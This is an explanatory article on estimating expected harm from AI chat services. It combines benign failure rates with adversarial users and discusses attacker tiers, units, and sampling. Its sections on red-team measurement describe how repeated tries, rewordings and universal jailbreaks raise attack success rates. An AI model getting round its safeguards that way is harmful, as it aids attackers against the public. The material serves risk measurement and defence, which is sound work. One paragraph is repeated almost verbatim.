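# Risk models that combine ordinary use of an AI system with a small share of capable adversaries

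## What these risk models estimate, and why one failure rate is not enough

Some AI risk models estimate how much harm a system will do over a stated period once people have access to it, counting both ordinary use and a small share of capable adversaries. They apply mainly to language models, the programs behind chat services. Nearly all users want help with ordinary matters, but the system occasionally gives one of them a response that could hurt somebody. A few users want help doing harm and work at getting it. The models estimate the harm from each group separately and add the results. This is old arithmetic that insurers use to set prices and security analysts use to compare the risks of attack on different targets.

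An invented example shows why the two groups need separate treatment. Two testers examine the same chat service. The first draws 20,000 queries at random from a week of ordinary use and finds two harmful responses, a failure rate of 0.01 percent. The second writes 100 requests that the service should refuse, such as requests for working malware, and rewords each up to 50 times. She gets what she asked for on 80 of them, a failure rate of 80 percent. Both rates are correct, and they differ because the testers used different queries and allowed themselves different numbers of tries.

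Neither figure estimates the harm to expect from deployment. The first leaves out attackers, who may be so rare that a sample of 20,000 contains none, and the second doesn't account for that rarity. Both also measure only the response, not what people do with it.

An operator who watched only one failure rate, pooled over all traffic, would hardly notice attackers, even if they caused most of the damage. If one query in 100,000 came from an attacker and every attack succeeded, that rate would rise from 0.01 percent to about 0.011 percent.

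The table defines the basic terms, with examples from the same invented service.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign traffic | Queries from users who do not intend harm | A parent asks how much paracetamol is safe for a child |
| Adversarial user | A user who deliberately tries to get harmful help from the system | A thief poses as a security teacher to obtain malware |
| Average-case failure rate | The probability of a harmful response to a query drawn at random from a stated body of traffic | 2 harmful responses in 20,000 ordinary queries |
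| Worst-case failure rate | The probability of a harmful response when someone picks the inputs to make the system fail | 80 of 100 forbidden requests succeed within 50 tries |
| Safeguards | Measures that hinder misuse, such as refusal training, classifiers and account bans | A filter blocks any response that contains malware |
| Red team | People paid to test safeguards by trying to get round them in a controlled exercise | The second tester |
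| Uplift | The increase over the baseline, in an actor's success or in total expected harm, that access to the AI system causes | A gang's frauds succeed 5 times in 100 without the service and 8 times with it |
| Expected harm | The probability-weighted average harm over a stated period, in a stated unit | A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $50 million loss comes to $50,000 a year |

The first tester's figure is also the benign failure rate, the probability that a query from benign traffic gets a harmful response. The baseline in the definition of uplift is what the same actors would achieve if the AI system were unavailable.

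### Average-case and worst-case rates

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Both used the same 313 harmful questions from a public test set, without any trick wording. In the first test, the model answered each question once, always choosing its most likely next word. An automated judge found harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the questions. In the second, the model chose its words with some randomness, as chat services commonly do, and answered each question 10,000 times. This time, 74 percent of the questions had at least one harmful answer. All five models in the experiment were small and open, so the percentages do not carry over to large commercial systems. However, drawing more answers should raise the chance of getting a harmful one from any model that chooses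 its words with some randomness.

The chance of a harmful answer depends on wording as well as persistence. The same researchers had another model reword each question in 25 innocent ways. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million tries. One of the rewordings raised that rate to 28 percent.

These results suggest a more exact way to put the distinction. Write *q(c)* for the probability that the model gives a harmful response to query *c*. The average-case rate is the mean of *q(c)* over the queries that people actually send. The worst-case rate is the highest *q(c)* that anyone can find. Angell and colleagues work with a version that depends on volume, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries has a *q(c)* above some threshold *t*:

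1 − P(*q(c)* ≤ *t*)ⁿ

If one query in 10,000 lies above the threshold, the chance of encountering at least one such query is about 10 percent in 1,000 queries, 63 percent in 10,000, and close to 100 percent in 100,000. Even random traffic will therefore eventually include such queries, and an adversarial user searches for them deliberately.

Nobody can try every possible input, so a red team's result is at best a lower bound on the true worst case. Red teams usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of harmful requests on which an attacker obtains a harmful response. ASR@N is the rate when the attacker may try each request N times. The number of tries can account for most of the measured rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison of two attack methods on an older Llama model, in which one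 method scored 89 percent and the other 31 percent. The higher-scoring method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the other had one. A request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

The judge can also shift the measured rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give a worked case in which attackers actually succeed half the time against each of two systems. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time on both reports a success rate of 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistake on their answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues more generally that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the tester elicits and scores responses, what sort of attacker the tester assumes,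 and how the tester samples.

The same paper calculates how much a run with no failures should reassure a tester. If a model's true harm rate is either 1 percent or half that, a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. If the rate is either 0.1 percent or half that, the same run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, which is hardly any evidence. When the higher rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean run of 100,000 prompts cannot shift the odds toward half that rate by a factor of two. A sample like the first tester's can therefore support a claim about common failures, but it provides very little evidence about rare and severe ones.

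The hypothetical 80 percent figure should not be taken as typical of the strongest commercial models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 resisted 89 percent of attacks even in the attack family where it did worst. The study still describes the gap between safety in casual use and safety under attack as wide.

### From a harmful response to harm in the world

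A failure rate measures how often a system produces harmful responses, meaning text that a human or automated judge has marked as harmful. Expected harm concerns events in the world, such as a theft, a poisoning, or a hospital whose computers stop working.

Some responses that count as failures would hurt nobody. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large published study. They also judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy for only one of the ten prompts in the political activities category. Other responses are bad but add little harm, because the user could have found the same information in a library. A few might supply the one step that a competent attacker could not manage alone. A test that counts each of these responses as one failure does not measure how much damage they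 could do.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. They also point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

How often people make a kind of request also matters. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of the self-harm prompts (97.8 percent) and the hate and toxicity prompts (95.1 percent) in one benchmark. Yu and colleagues multiplied each non-refusal rate by the share of such requests in a collection of real conversations, and estimated about 1 exposure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate and toxicity. These estimates still only count responses and don't measure their consequences.

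For adversarial users, the estimate must also subtract the harm they would have caused without the service. If 100 gangs like the one in the table each attempt one fraud, about eight frauds succeed with the service, but five would have succeeded anyway, so the service is responsible for about three. Counting all eight would measure the total harm from fraudsters who use AI, which can be much larger than the harm the service adds.

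An expected value is an average, and actual outcomes vary around it. Angell and colleagues give the example of a service that handles a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. At exactly that chance, the expected number of harmful responses is one a day, but the probability of at least one on any given day is about 63 percent, and some days will have two or three. The average is a fair guide to a typical year when harms are small and frequent, but not when the harm is a rare catastrophe, since most years have no losses and one year has a disaster. The $50,000 a year in the table could equally describe 500 losses of $100 each, which few people would regard as the same as a rare catastrophe.

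### Where the arithmetic comes from

Insurers have long calculated average loss by multiplying frequency by severity. Werner and Modlin (2016), in the actuarial textbook *Basic Ratemaking*, define frequency as claims per insured unit and severity as the average cost of a claim. In their example, an insurer covers 2 million units and receives 100,000 claims that cost $300 million in total. The frequency is 5 percent and the severity is $3,000, so each unit's premium has to cover an average loss of $150. They add that premiums should balance costs for each class of customer as well as overall, because a steelworker on high-rise buildings is more likely to make an injury claim than an office clerk. An insurer that charged both the average would collect enough money in total but charge each the wrong price. Risk models keep adversarial users separate from benign traffic for a similar reason.

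Security analysis adds somebody who decides to cause the loss. The standard formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, and Willis and colleagues at RAND (2005), in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, set it out in probabilistic terms. They wrote during an argument about money. In fiscal year 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security had shared $675 million among 50 urban areas, and critics complained that the grants did not follow the risk. The parties did not agree on what risk was. Some had in mind the cities that terrorists most wanted to hit, others the places with exposed infrastructure, and others the places where an attack would kill the most people. Willis and colleagues gave each of these ideas its own term:

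Risk = P(*A*) × P(*D* | *A*) × E(*L* | *A* and *D*)

Here *A* is the event that somebody attacks, *D* the event that the attack does damage, and *L* the size of the loss. The vertical bar means "given that", and E is the expected value. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a particular target in a particular way during a stated period, and an attack requires both intent and capability. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack does damage, and consequence is the average loss when it does. In an invented example, a stadium faces a 2 percent chance of a car bomb in a year, the bomb has a 30 percent chance of doing damage, and the average loss when it does is $100 million. The stadium's risk is then $600,000 a year.

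This way of dividing the problem became common. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, finds that the literature generally treats terrorism risk as a function of the same three components.

The terrorism formula resembles the insurer's with one more factor, but its inputs are much harder to obtain. An insurer can count last year's claims, whereas RAND's analysts thought threat was probably their most uncertain term, because it depends on the goals and abilities of groups about which little may be known. They also warned that terrorists might respond to stronger defences in New York by attacking somewhere less protected, in which case changing one factor would also change another.

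A model of a public AI service needs both traditions. Benign traffic resembles an insurer's pool of policies. There is a lot of it, nobody in it is trying to cause a loss, and an operator can estimate the failure rate by sampling. The security formula fits adversarial users, with the number of attempts as the threat, the chance of success as the vulnerability, and the harm per success as the consequence. Total expected harm is the sum of the expected harm from benign traffic and from adversarial users.

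### Who uses such estimates

These numbers are useful to developers deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards, to the government institutes that test models, and to regulators. How much these groups rely on them today is less clear. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, notes that the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do, but not for the harm that would result. It describes the quantification of AI risk as still in its infancy.

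According to Murray and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their frameworks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. An estimate of expected harm can be part of that evidence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI stresses systematic modelling of possible harms. Britain's AI Security Institute awarded a grant for Angell and colleagues' work on measuring rare failures.

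Following the example of aviation, Murray and colleagues want estimates that regulators can compare with a stated limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An estimate of expected harm would let a developer or regulator make the same kind of comparison for an AI system.

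Keeping the two parts of the estimate separate matters most when a developer is choosing safeguards. A better malware filter will do little to reduce expected harm if most of it comes from wrong medical answers to ordinary users. If a handful of skilled attackers account for most of the harm, halving a 0.01 percent failure rate in ordinary use would barely reduce the total.

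## The mixture formula and a worked example

A developer choosing between a better malware filter and better medical answers needs to know how much harm comes from each group of users. A short formula gives the answer. Pick one query at random from all those that a service receives. With probability *p* it comes from an adversarial user, and with probability 1 − *p* it belongs to benign traffic, so *p* is the adversarial share measured in queries. Let *r* be the benign failure rate and *s* the probability that an adversarial query gets a harmful response. The random query then gets a harmful response with probability

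(1 − *p*) *r* + *p s*

Multiplying this by *V*, the number of queries in the period, gives the expected number of harmful responses. The last step is to weight each part by the average harm that follows one harmful response, *h_b* for benign traffic and *h_a* for adversarial users:

E[*H*] = *V* [(1 − *p*) *r h_b* + *p s h_a*]

The mixture formula takes its name from statistics, where a mixture is a population that combines several groups in fixed proportions. Published models use similar formulas. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the yearly number of attacks of each kind by the chance of success and the harm per success, then add up the products. They model only misuse, so their sum has no benign term.

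If *q(c)* is again the probability of a harmful response to query *c*, then *r* is the mean of *q(c)* over benign queries, and *s* is its mean over the queries that adversarial users actually send, not the worst-case rate. A red team that succeeds on 80 percent of its requests has measured *s* only if real attackers make similar requests with similar skill and persistence.

The two harm figures are also averages. Many harmful responses cause no actual harm, and each of those counts as zero. For adversarial users, *h_a* should include only harm beyond the baseline. The formula does not require queries to be independent, because expected values add up even when events are linked. The total is right as long as the averages are.

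Because *r* and *s* describe different traffic, they need different test sets. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another but about 0.06 against the real queries. A failure rate on those prompts is therefore a poor estimate of *r*. It might be a better estimate of *s*, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

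A hypothetical chat service receives 1 billion queries a day. One query in 10,000 comes from an adversarial user (*p* = 0.0001). One benign query in a million gets a harmful response (*r* = 0.000001), as does one adversarial query in 20 (*s* = 0.05). Each day, the 999.9 million benign queries produce about 1,000 harmful responses, and the 100,000 adversarial queries produce 5,000.

### The break-even share

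Adversarial users of this service send a ten-thousandth of the queries and receive five of every six harmful responses. If there were fewer of them, the two groups would at some point receive equal numbers. That happens when (1 − *p*) *r* = *p s*, and solving for *p* gives the break-even share:

*p** = *r* / (*r* + *s*)

With the example's rates, *p** is about 0.00002, or one query in 50,000. At that share, the service would receive 20,000 adversarial queries a day, and 1,000 of them would succeed.

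The volume *V* cancels out, so growth in traffic does not change which group receives more harmful responses, as long as the shares and rates stay the same. Because *r* is so much smaller than *s*, the break-even share is almost exactly *r*/*s*, so making ordinary use safer lowers it proportionally. If the developer made ordinary use ten times safer, the break-even share would drop to one query in 500,000, and attackers sending more than that share of queries would receive most of the remaining harmful responses.

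An operator can compare the break-even share with a rough estimate of the real one. Suppose the operator knows *p* only to within a factor of ten in either direction, from one query in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Adversarial users would then obtain between 500 and 50,000 harmful responses a day, against 1,000 for everyone else, so the operator could not tell which group receives more.

So far the comparison has only counted responses, which puts a wrong cooking time on a par with working malware. Suppose that a harmful response to an ordinary user does $10 of harm on average, and that one to an adversarial user does 100 times as much, $1,000. The expected harm is now about $10,000 a day from benign traffic and $5 million a day from adversarial users. The break-even share for harm needs the same weights:

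*p** = *r h_b* / (*r h_b* + *s h_a*)

This comes to one query in 5 million, or 200 adversarial queries a day. Even the operator's lowest estimate of *p* is 50 times higher, so adversarial users cause most of the harm anywhere in the estimated range. Halving the benign failure rate would prevent about $5,000 of harm a day, while halving the adversarial success rate would prevent $2.5 million.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that *h_a* is 100 times *h_b*, but people also attack chat services for fun. If most adversarial users wanted nothing worse than an obscene poem, *h_a* might be $1, and benign traffic would account for two thirds of the harm even though adversarial users received most of the harmful responses. The two groups do equal harm when *h_a* is a fifth of *h_b*.

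### Attackers of different skill

A success rate of 5 percent could describe attackers who are all about equally good. It could also describe a crowd of beginners and a few experts. To tell these cases apart, the formula needs attacker tiers, classes of adversaries grouped by skill and resources. Let *w_k* be the fraction of adversarial queries that comes from tier *k*, with its own success rate *s_k* and its own harm per success *h_k*. The fractions add up to 1, and the adversarial part of the formula becomes

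*V p* Σ *w_k s_k h_k*

where Σ means that the products for all the tiers are added together.

Suppose beginners send 95 percent of the invented service's adversarial queries and succeed 1 percent of the time, while experts send the other 5 percent and succeed 81 percent of the time. The average success rate is still 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.05. Beginners send 95,000 queries a day and obtain 950 harmful responses. Experts send 5,000 and obtain 4,050, or 81 percent of the adversarial total. Expert queries are only one in 200,000 of all the queries the service receives, but they produce four times as many harmful responses as all benign traffic.

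The split doesn't change the expected number of harmful responses, but it affects what a developer should do about them. A filter that stopped every beginner but no experts would prevent 950 harmful responses a day, while one that cut the experts' success rate from 81 to 60 percent would prevent 1,050.

Red-team results also depend on the testers' skill. A team of beginners would measure a success rate of 1 percent, and an operator who applied that rate to all adversarial queries would predict 1,000 successes a day. A team of experts would measure 81 percent, and the operator would predict 81,000. The true figure is 5,000. To calculate it, the operator needs both success rates and the share of queries from each tier.

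Each tier also needs its own harm figure, because experts may attempt more damaging things than beginners. If skill and harm rise together in this way, multiplying an overall success rate by an overall harm figure gives the wrong total.

Less skilled attackers can account for most of the expected harm. Anterola and colleagues divide cyberattackers into five tiers, from low-skill criminals to state-level teams, and estimate the harm that public access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, could add. Their illustrative total is $67.9 billion a year, and the lowest two tiers account for 73 percent of it. Low-skill phishing for passwords contributes 16 million additional attempts a year, of which 12 percent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, or $19.2 billion in total. A successful strategic attack on a whole country costs $10 billion, but access to Mythos Preview adds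 about one attempt every four years, with a 0.1 percent chance of success, so the expected harm is $2.4 million a year.

These figures show how a large number of attempts can outweigh both skill and severity, but they are weak evidence that this happens in reality. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs for each tier to fit an outside estimate of total cybercrime, and they attribute the dominance of the low tiers to their modelling choices.

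### Queries, attempts and people

Multiplication gives a meaningful answer only if the units of the factors match. A ransomware estimate in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows the units cancelling properly:

10 actors × 200 attacks per actor per year × 0.064 successes per attack × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million per year

The units of actors, attacks and successes cancel, leaving dollars per year. Consistent units also let us check an estimate against something familiar. Replacing the total damage with an average ransom of $165,000 in the same calculation gives each criminal group an income of about $2.1 million a year. For a group of ten, that is $210,000 per person before costs, which the paper treats as plausible.

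Models of AI misuse can easily go wrong here because evidence about the two groups of users tends to come in different units. Operators measure benign failures per query, while analysts of serious misuse often think in terms of whole projects. For example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a misuse attempt as a case in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Such an attempt may involve hundreds of queries.

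Suppose each misuse attempt on the invented service lasts 20 days and takes 20 queries a day, or 400 in all. If traffic is steady, the 100,000 adversarial queries a day amount to 250 attempts a day. If 5 percent of attempts succeed and each success does $400,000 of harm, then 12.5 attempts succeed per day on average, and the expected daily harm is again $5 million.

An attempt takes 400 queries, so the 100,000 queries that adversarial users send each day amount to 250 attempts. If, as in the threat assessment, 5 percent of attempts succeed and each success does $400,000 of harm, the expected harm is $5 million a day. Multiplying the success rate and the harm per success by 100,000 queries instead of 250 attempts treats every query as a complete attempt and gives $2 billion a day, which is 400 times too high. Multiplying 250 attempts by the harm per response understates the harm by the same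 factor.

| Calculation | Number per day | Success rate | Harm per success | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By query | 100,000 queries | 5% of queries get a harmful response | $1,000 | $5 million |
| By attempt | 250 attempts | 5% of attempts cause real harm | $400,000 | $5 million |
| Mixed: queries, but success and harm per attempt | 100,000 queries | 5% of attempts cause real harm | $400,000 | $2 billion |
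| Mixed: attempts, but success and harm per query | 250 attempts | 5% of queries get a harmful response | $1,000 | $12,500 |

The example sets two different rates at 5 percent to show how easily they can be confused. One is the share of queries that bring a harmful response, so an average attempt of 400 queries brings 20. The other is the share of attempts that end in harm to anybody, or one in 20. There are therefore 400 harmful responses for every successful attempt, and dividing $400,000 by 400 gives the $1,000 per response in the table's first row.

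To convert in general, let *m* be the average number of queries in an attempt. The number of attempts is *pV*/*m*, and the adversarial term becomes

(*pV*/*m*) × (chance that an attempt succeeds) × (harm per successful attempt)

The benign term can stay in queries because both terms are now in dollars per day. An analyst who wants a single per-query rate can instead divide the chance that an attempt succeeds by *m*. In the example, this gives 0.000125 successful attempts per query, and the matching harm figure is still $400,000.

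The adversarial share in the formula is a share of queries, which can differ from the share of users. If the service has 100 million users on an average day who send an average of ten queries each, and its 100,000 adversarial queries come from 5,000 people who send 20 each, then adversarial users make up one user in 20,000 but send one query in 10,000. The share of queries equals the share of users multiplied by the number of queries an adversarial user sends and divided by the number an average user sends, or 0.00005 × 20/10 = 0.0001. An operator who put the share of users into the formula would halve the estimate of adversarial harm.

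*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate ASR@N per request, not per try. A risk model that uses a red team's ASR@50 must therefore multiply it by the number of requests, each of which can take up to 50 queries. Multiplying it by the number of queries could overstate the successes many times over. How fast the success rate grows with the number of tries depends on the attacker and the model.

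Kaur finds the same confusion in how testers count their evidence. An expert who sends 100 queries, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial, because the queries are not independent. Counting them as 100 trials makes a failed attack look like much stronger evidence of safety than it is.

The mixture formula uses the rate of harmful answers per response, since ordinary users normally receive one response to each query. Published results cannot always be converted to that rate. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, which gave harmful answers to four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2 percent. Testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report does not include the number of harmful responses. If each of the four prompts produced one to five harmful responses, the rate per response is between 0.24 and 1.2 percent.

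### The expected number and the chance of at least one

Once the units match, the formula gives an expected number of events or an expected amount of harm. It does not give the probability that something happens. Suppose that each of *n* independent queries has a small chance *q* of causing some event. The probability that none of them does is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which for small *q* is very close to exp(−*nq*), where exp is the exponential function. The expected number of events is *nq*, usually written λ, so

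P(at least one event) = 1 − exp(−λ)

| Expected number of events (λ) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The two columns are nearly equal for very small values, which may be why people confuse them. Angell and colleagues approximate the chance of at least one harmful response by *nq*, which gives 100 percent instead of 63 percent in their example of a million daily queries. The approximation is good only when *nq* is well below 1, and it gives probabilities over 100 percent when *nq* is above 1.

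Queries do not all carry the same risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, allow for this by giving each query its own probability *q_i* of producing a particular behaviour. They define aggregate risk as the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces it:

1 − (1 − *q_1*)(1 − *q_2*) … (1 − *q_n*)

If every *q_i* is small, this is again close to 1 − exp(−λ), where λ is now the sum of the individual probabilities. The shortcut fails when the risk comes from a few queries with high probabilities. If one query has a 50 percent chance of failure and the others have none, the expected number of failures, λ, is 0.5. The shortcut then gives a 39 percent chance of at least one failure, but the actual chance is 50 percent. Jones and colleagues use the chance of at least one failure because they consider behaviour so dangerous that a single failure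 could be catastrophic.

This probability is useless for frequent small harms. The hypothetical service produces about 6,000 harmful responses a day, so the probability of at least one is practically 100 percent. If the developer cut the number to 3,000, the harm would halve, but the probability would still be practically 100 percent. For these harms, an operator should track the expected number of harmful responses and the expected harm.

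Rare catastrophes call for the opposite choice. An *h_a* of $1,000 could describe many modest frauds. It could also describe a world in which almost every harmful response to an adversarial user causes no damage, but one in 10 million leads to a disaster that costs $10 billion. The average harm per response is $1,000 in both cases, so the expected harm from adversarial users is also the same, about $1.8 billion a year.

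In the second world, adversarial users obtain 1.825 million harmful responses a year, so the expected number of disasters is 0.1825. The chance of at least one is about 17 percent in one year and 84 percent over ten years, if nothing else changes. An operator who judged the service by last year's damage would probably conclude it was harmless. Halving the adversarial success rate would reduce the one-year chance to about 9 percent, but the ten-year chance only to 60 percent.

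Unlike the expected harm, these probabilities depend on disasters being independent of one another. Disasters might come in clusters if many attackers used the same universal jailbreak, a reusable method that makes a model answer nearly any request as if it had no safeguards. If disasters always came five at a time, the expected number would still be 0.1825 a year, but the chance of a year with any disaster would fall to about 4 percent, and the harm in such a year would be five times as great.

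Safety thresholds can refer to either quantity. Clymer and colleagues state their safety case's main claim in terms of expected harm, which a developer might measure in deaths or dollars a year. California's SB-53, a law on the most advanced AI models, addresses catastrophes, including single incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues compare expected yearly harm to that $1 billion figure, but warn that most of their total comes from small crimes that could never reach it individually. If the invented service enabled only frauds of $1,000 each, it would cause $1.8 billion of harm a year without a single billion-dollar incident. If the same expected harm came from rare disasters, there would be a one in six chance of such an incident each year.

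## Measuring query volume and the failure rate of ordinary use

The query volume *V* and the benign failure rate *r* should be the easiest inputs to measure, because every query and response passes through the operator's computers. Outsiders have to rely on what operators publish, which is mostly about volume.

### How many queries

Providers tend to report how many people use their systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and had 1.2 billion by late September, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Google reported 950 million monthly users for its Gemini app in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported in October that the app had passed 1 billion. The two companies' figures are not comparable, because somebody who opens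 an app once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count in four.

Providers measure use of their APIs, which let customers' software call a model directly, in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Google's API traffic grew from about 22 billion tokens a minute in July to nearly 32 billion in October, or about 46 trillion a day. The number of queries depends on their length. Google's API would handle 46 billion queries a day if an average query and its response took 1,000 tokens, but only 460 million if customers mostly sent long documents and computer code and the average were 100,000. Business Today's *The AI War* (2026) reports that Google as a whole was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May, seven times as many as a year earlier, but some of that increase may have come from longer queries.

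The mixture formula requires a count of queries. OpenAI said ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. That count is now old. At its 2025 developer conference, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users. If the two figures belong to roughly the same period, the average weekly user sent about three prompts a day, and 1.2 billion such users would send nearly 4 billion. The true number may be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Between 3 and 6 billion prompts a day seems a reasonable guess. Expected harm is proportional to the query volume *V*, so if the volume is off by a factor of two, the total is too. That error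 is small compared with the uncertainty in *r*.

The same OpenAI release does not include the total number of messages. Its charts show regional growth relative to July 2023. They also leave out users under 18, who are part of benign traffic and may be among the people bad answers hurt most.

What counts as one query is also unclear, because an AI agent may call a model hundreds of times to carry out a single instruction. If *V* counts instructions, *r* must be the chance that an instruction leads to a harmful result, however many calls it takes.

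### Sampling and grading ordinary traffic

To estimate *r*, an operator draws queries at random from its logs, sets aside any that it can trace to adversarial users, and grades the responses. It then calculates which failure rates are consistent with the result. The sample has to be random because a sample of user complaints, for example, would overrepresent failures that people notice and miss a wrong drug dose that the user believed. Taking only one query from each conversation is also safest, because a model that has failed once in a conversation may well fail again.

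Automated graders make it practical to check large samples, but they can miss most failures. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 real conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved and produced a corrected version of each. They then tested tools that flag unsafe content on both sets. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged eight of the 68 bad conversations and none of the corrected ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model given a description of each type of failure, flagged 61 of the bad conversations and five of the corrected ones.

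On traffic like this, an operator who used the first tool would measure about an eighth of the true failure rate. The second tool would overstate the rate, because failures are so rare in ordinary traffic that nearly all its alarms would be false. The operator would have to correct for these false alarms, as in estimates of the adversarial share.

Even a perfect grader leaves uncertainty about the rate. Suppose it finds no failures in *n* responses. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or about exp(−*nr*). This chance is 5 percent when *nr* is about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound is

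*r* ≈ 3/*n*

If a sample of n responses contains no failures, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one such sample in 20 would contain no failures. After 10,000 responses without a failure, the bound is 0.0003. For a service with a billion queries a day, a sample of this size cannot rule out 300,000 failures a day, though the actual number may be far lower.

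| Clean responses | 95% upper bound on *r* | Failures a day at the bound, with 1 billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.000003 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.000001 | 1,000 |

Establishing a bound of one in a million on the failure rate takes about 3 million responses with no failures. A person who graded one response a minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, a sample of 3 million would contain three failures on average and would contain none only 5 percent of the time. To have a good chance of establishing the bound with this sample, the true rate has to be much lower than one in a million.

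A sample that contains failures gives both a lower and an upper bound on the failure rate. The first tester in the opening example found two failures in 20,000 responses, which gives a 95 percent interval from about 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 2,800. At a billion queries a day, that is between 12,000 and 360,000 failures a day. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures found, and only indirectly on the number of responses read. It takes about 100 failures to estimate a rate to within 20 percent either way, so if the true rate were one in a million, testers would have to grade about 100 million responses.

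### Sampling risky topics more heavily

Most people ask chat services about things like recipes and spreadsheets, where a harmful response is very unlikely. An operator can save effort by dividing traffic into groups, or strata, and drawing more heavily from the risky ones. If stratum *j* makes up a fraction *W_j* of benign traffic and has a failure rate *r_j*, the overall rate is

*r* = Σ *W_j r_j*

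The weights *W_j* undo the over-sampling.

Suppose that 1 percent of benign queries to the invented service concern risky topics, such as drug doses, and that 9 in 100,000 of these get a harmful response. In the other 99 percent, the failure rate is 1 in 10 million. The overall rate is still about one in a million, as in the earlier example, and risky topics account for nine in ten failures. A random sample of 100,000 responses would probably contain no failures. If the operator instead drew 90,000 responses from the risky topics and 10,000 from the rest, it would find about eight failures. Dividing eight by 90,000 and multiplying by the 1 percent share gives an overall rate of 0.9 in a million, close to the true rate. If the operator ignored the oversampling and divided eight by 100,000, its estimate would be 80 times too high.

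The operator now knows very little about the 99 percent of its traffic that involves ordinary topics, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. The 10,000 clean responses on those topics only bound their failure rate at 0.0003, so the upper bound on the overall rate is hardly lower. A single failure among them would have carried about 890 times the weight of a failure on a risky topic and raised the estimate to about 1 in 10,000.

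The standard rule for rare failures is to sample each stratum in proportion to its share of traffic times the square root of its failure rate. In the example, risky topics should get about 23 percent of the sample. That split gives an estimate as precise as one from a random sample six times the size, whereas the split that gave them 90 percent is barely better than random sampling. If the operator wanted to estimate harm rather than count failures, and a failure on a risky topic did ten times as much harm as any other, risky topics should get about three quarters of the sample.

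The rule requires a rough idea of the rates before sampling starts. An operator can get this from a small pilot study, but however it chooses the strata, it can still miss failures in a topic that nobody thought was risky and that the sample barely covers. Sorting the traffic is less difficult, since OpenAI already uses an automated classifier to put messages into 53 categories for its usage statistics.

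The total can be wrong even if the weights are correct. Yu and colleagues used the same weighting by topic in their estimates for Claude 3 Haiku, but they took the failure rates from benchmark prompts rather than real queries.

### Forecasting from small samples

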